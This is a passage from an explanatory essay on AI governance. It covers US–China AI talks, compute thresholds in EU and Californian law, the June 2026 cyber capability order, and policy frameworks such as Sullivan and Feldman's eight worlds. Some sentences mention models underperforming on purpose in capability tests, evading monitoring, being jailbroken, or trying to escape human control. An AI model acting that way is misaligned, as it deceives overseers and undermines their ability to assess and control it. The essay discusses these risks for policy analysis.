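A crisis channel can also be useful without a definition of the emergencies it covers. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 had no such list, and leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to avoid misreading each other's naval movements. But a channel doesn't work if one side won't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary makes a sensible case for agreeing in advance which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a government that fails to comply.

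### What has happened since

According to the same commentary, Chinese negotiators said they had been short of time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. Asked by a reporter on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, China's foreign ministry referred the question to another department. On 10 November Bessent said the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be a real addition to the September texts and could help both countries without requiring either to open its laboratories.

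The leaders met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief report from a news aggregator, says that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. In September Trump had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The most specific reported result is the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described. Neither government appears to have published a list of guardrails, a definition of an incident or an announcement that the channel is working. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held a separate round of talks in November. On 24 November a caption in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the next round as due that month.

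The two countries kept competing during the talks. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further limit China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and he may be right, since both countries can keep a person involved in major attacks without losing their place in the AI race. An agreement to slow frontier development would be much harder to separate from that race.

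Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump said after Shenzhen that they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but BigGo Finance reports that they did not discuss a definition.

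## Categories proposed in place of the distinction

Governments can regulate powerful AI without deciding where narrow AI ends and AGI begins. They can base rules on another property, such as how many uses a model has, how much computing went into it, or whether it can break into computers, and several laws already do this. Researchers have also proposed categories based on AI's effects and on who builds it.

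### General-purpose AI in the EU

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use. This approach works badly for a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which has no single intended use and may be built into thousands of other companies' products. Legislators therefore added a category for general-purpose AI models. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many systems.

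The main purpose is to pass information along the supply chain. A company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model needs to know where the model fails, so the model's developer has to give the company documentation. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 offer a rough test. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not count, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

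The main objection is that generality is a poor guide to danger. A chatbot small enough to run on a good laptop can pass the Commission's test. The Act deals with this by giving extra duties to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These developers must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Such capabilities would be difficult to judge, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can add models below that threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

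### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly additions and multiplications, used to train a model. For a language model, a common estimate is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

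California's threshold is ten times higher. Its 2025 law on frontier AI defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Developers of such models have further duties if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment.

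Compute measures the effort that went into a model, which is only a proxy for what the model can do. Its main advantage is that a company can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. California's law requires the Department of Technology, in its annual review of the definitions, to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

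The proxy now looks much weaker. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, so it is comparable with California's threshold. Most Claude models released in 2026 are therefore not frontier models under Californian law, though some were among the most capable in the world.

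Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the same discussion, thinks its largest models may well be above it. The company would then still have to publish a general safety framework, but it would not have to publish the report required for each new frontier model when it releases a model below the threshold. Outsiders have also struggled to verify how much computation went into training the models. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, but now thinks several of them took less than 10²⁶.

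If California lowered its threshold to 10²⁵ operations, GPT-4 would count as a frontier model, although much better models have long since replaced it. Outsiders estimate that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022. Any fixed threshold will also go out of date as algorithms improve, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If these cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by three quarters each year, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 2 × 10²⁵ next year and 5 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below even the EU's threshold.

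This is a bigger problem for treaties than for California, since many proposed agreements would rely on inspectors finding large data centres. A modern AI chip might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. The 5 × 10²⁴ model would need fewer than 1,500, which a government could hide much more easily. backslashN fears that small, unmonitored groups of chips may already be dangerous. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and that the strongest models may still need more than 10²⁶ operations. If he is right, inspection can work for some time, but better algorithms will lower that figure too.

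The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already objected that California's line left out DeepSeek's latest models, which US government testers found far easier to hijack and jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than similar American ones. If a model is not very capable, it can do little harm even when it is easy to jailbreak, so their omission is weaker evidence against the line than Kaplan's disclosure.

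In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before its developers train it to solve problems and follow instructions. Companies would adopt common limits on loss and would not cross one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in the algorithms used for pretraining, but it doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterwards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored much lower on the index, 137 against 149.

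Kaplan also warns that limiting loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors.

### Capability tests

A test of what a model can do will catch a dangerous model however cheaply its developer trained it. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses such a test to decide which models the government should see early. Much of the pressure for the order came from Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order identifies what it calls "covered frontier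 models" in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and help to set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model meets it, even while the model is still under development.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together.

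The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for defining the category. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval. Defense One reports that an earlier draft provided for 90 days of access instead of 30. In *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, heise online doubts that companies will feel free to refuse and describes them as "voluntold".

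The order uses "frontier" in an unusual way, because it does not require a model to have general ability. A program that could only break into computers could be a covered frontier model, while a very capable general-purpose model that was very bad at hacking could not. That makes sense for an order about cybersecurity, though it may confuse people who know the term from California's law.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a company to train a model to get a particular result, and publishing the questions might help hackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it fairly.

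The main objection to capability tests is that they show only what testers managed to get a model to do. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the supporting software, and a similar difference in scores could easily move a model across a threshold. A model might also do badly on purpose. Testing can also come too late, because the order counts its 30 days back from a planned release. It therefore sets no date for sharing a model that a company uses only internally, perhaps to build its next model.

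California may try to close that gap. An official report in November 2026 recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The cap would apply to an activity, so officials could use it without deciding whether the model was AGI.

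### Transformative AI

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted to plan for enormous changes without having to predict what kind of machine would cause them. Under this definition, a large collection of narrow systems could be transformative, while an AGI that cost more to run than human workers might not be. Michael Horowitz later used the same term for AI between narrow systems and superintelligence.

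Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the same organisation, later suggested a measure of this, under which AI would be transformative if it made the world economy grow about ten times as fast. An increase in growth from 3 to 30 per cent a year would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three.

Nobody can apply a definition based on effects until the effects have happened. The historian Arnold Toynbee popularised the phrase "industrial revolution" in English in the 1880s, about a century after the revolution began. A law that applied only to transformative AI would be similarly late. As with economic definitions of AGI, a regulator could not tell whether a model belonged in the category just by examining it. The term is more useful for deciding what research to fund than for writing laws.

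### High and low AGI

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, keeps the term AGI but divides it by who builds a system and why. Companies sell low AGI to the public, improve it on a product schedule, and have to satisfy customers and regulators. High AGI belongs to the state, which develops it in secret for defence and intelligence. The names come from the study of international relations, where high politics concerns security and survival and low politics concerns matters such as trade, so "high" does not mean more capable.

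The categories are meant to show where rivals might still cooperate. Max relies on the political scientist Tom Casier, who found that the EU and Russia kept trading energy during a severe political crisis. People who solve practical problems together tend to think about each other concretely, while leaders who rarely deal with an adversary directly think about its intentions in the abstract. Max therefore expects governments to agree on technical standards for commercial AI even while they compete over military AI, and to fight over which systems count as commercial or military. When the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, for example, it turned a trade question into a security one.

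The main objection is that the same frontier model can fall on both sides of the boundary, since companies sell their models to the public and to armed forces. Max accepts that state programmes use civilian advances and that governments exploit the ambiguity. But a treaty cannot easily rely on a boundary that its members dispute.

Later events have also weakened the European example. Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's gas imports in 2021 and 19 per cent in 2024, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the EU has since decided to stop buying Russian gas. Practical cooperation can last through years of hostility and then collapse when the hostility becomes a war. Max himself lists the survival of cooperation on AI among the predictions that researchers still need to test.

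### A biological model and a frontier agent

Evo 2 is a specialised model that reads and writes DNA, released by the Arc Institute in California in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, so its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Researchers have used Evo models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data, but a more capable successor might help someone design a dangerous one.

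By comparison, a hypothetical but realistic frontier agent writes software and does research for hours without supervision, and its training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Category | Evo 2 | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI (EU) | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Systemic risk (EU, above 10²⁵) | Not covered | Covered |
| Frontier model (California, above 10²⁶) | Not covered | Not covered |
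| Biden's 2023 order (above 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biology) | Covered | Not covered |
| Covered frontier model (US, June 2026) | Not covered | Covered if it is good enough at hacking |
| Transformative AI | Not so far | Not so far |
| High or low AGI | Neither | Low, high or both, if it is AGI |

Evo 2's training compute exceeds the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose AI, but the model generates DNA instead of language or pictures, and all its tasks are in biology. The June 2026 order would not cover even a far more dangerous successor, because the order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities.

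Only Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, covers Evo 2, though it would have missed the agent. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The drafters had a specific danger in mind and wrote a separate rule for it.

A capability test for biology would be more direct than a compute threshold but harder to run. A computer can check within minutes whether a model has broken into a test server, but somebody has to make a newly designed virus to find out whether it works.

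Rules that apply to each model separately could also fail to cover what Evo 2 and an AI agent can do together. Evo 2's parameters are public, so an agent could run it for a user who knows little biology and explain the results, which could increase the danger even if neither model changed.

### Making policy without settling the question

Some researchers prefer to look for policies that people can support whatever they expect from AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it was a mistake to divide the debate into one camp worried about present harms and another worried about much more advanced systems. Methods for making today's systems reliable and understandable may also work on later ones, and the institutions governments set up now will influence how they handle those later systems.

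This is true of a lot of research, but it does not help when the two concerns call for different policies. A pause on frontier training does little for someone a crude hiring program has already rejected. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone added in 2020 that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several separate questions, including how advanced the AI is, how certain the harm is and how extreme it would be. A person can worry about an extreme harm from a system that already exists, such as Evo 2.

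In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the camps should agree on measures without agreeing on the reasons for them. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Judges often agree on who should win a case while disagreeing about the theory behind the decision. Similarly, one person might support independent testing of AI models because it could detect discrimination, and another because it could detect attempts to escape human control.

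Such an agreement is hard to interpret because its supporters deliberately left out their reasons. If there is money for only one set of tests, the two supporters of testing will want different ones, and the agreement gives them no basis for choosing. New evidence could also break the agreement. If researchers showed convincingly that models would not try to escape, one supporter might lose interest altogether. Such agreements are most useful for measures that work in much the same way whatever their purpose, such as protecting people who report wrongdoing at AI companies.

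A different approach is to write down the competing expectations and test each policy against all of them. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, ask three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or to "bounded and jagged" intelligence that is impressive but uneven and eventually hits limits? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to the frontier? Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and the eight combinations of answers are meant to guide American strategy:

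| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls, seek mutual restraint |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Protect its lead, slow down for safety, reassure other countries |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and prepare for AI-enabled attacks |
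| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Hold back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Invest for the long term and spread AI through industry and the armed forces |
| Six | No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared prosperity |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad quickly, perhaps as open-source models |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

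Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they think most likely and check that each policy makes sense there. Officials should then ask how much damage the policy would do in the other worlds, especially in World One, and whether they could reverse it. Investment in electricity, research and skilled people is useful in most of the eight worlds. Secrecy isn't useful in as many of them. It protects a lead in World One but achieves little in World Seven, where rivals can copy everything.

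The method requires probabilities, and the three questions are not independent. Suppose an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 30 per cent, the chance that catching up is hard at 40 per cent, and the chance that China races at 25 per cent. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives World One a probability of 3 per cent. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence. If the chance that China races is 80 per cent once superintelligence is reached, the probability of World One rises to nearly 10 per cent.

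A more serious objection is that the framework pairs "bounded" with "jagged," but today's best models are jagged and their progress may not be bounded. A model with serious gaps could automate AI research and start the rapid improvement that the framework places only in Worlds One to Four. An official who saw the gaps might plan for the other worlds by mistake.

The three questions also leave out whether anybody could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control within several of the worlds, and say they might add a question about beneficial and dangerous superintelligence if superintelligence came within reach. By then it could be too late to choose a different policy.
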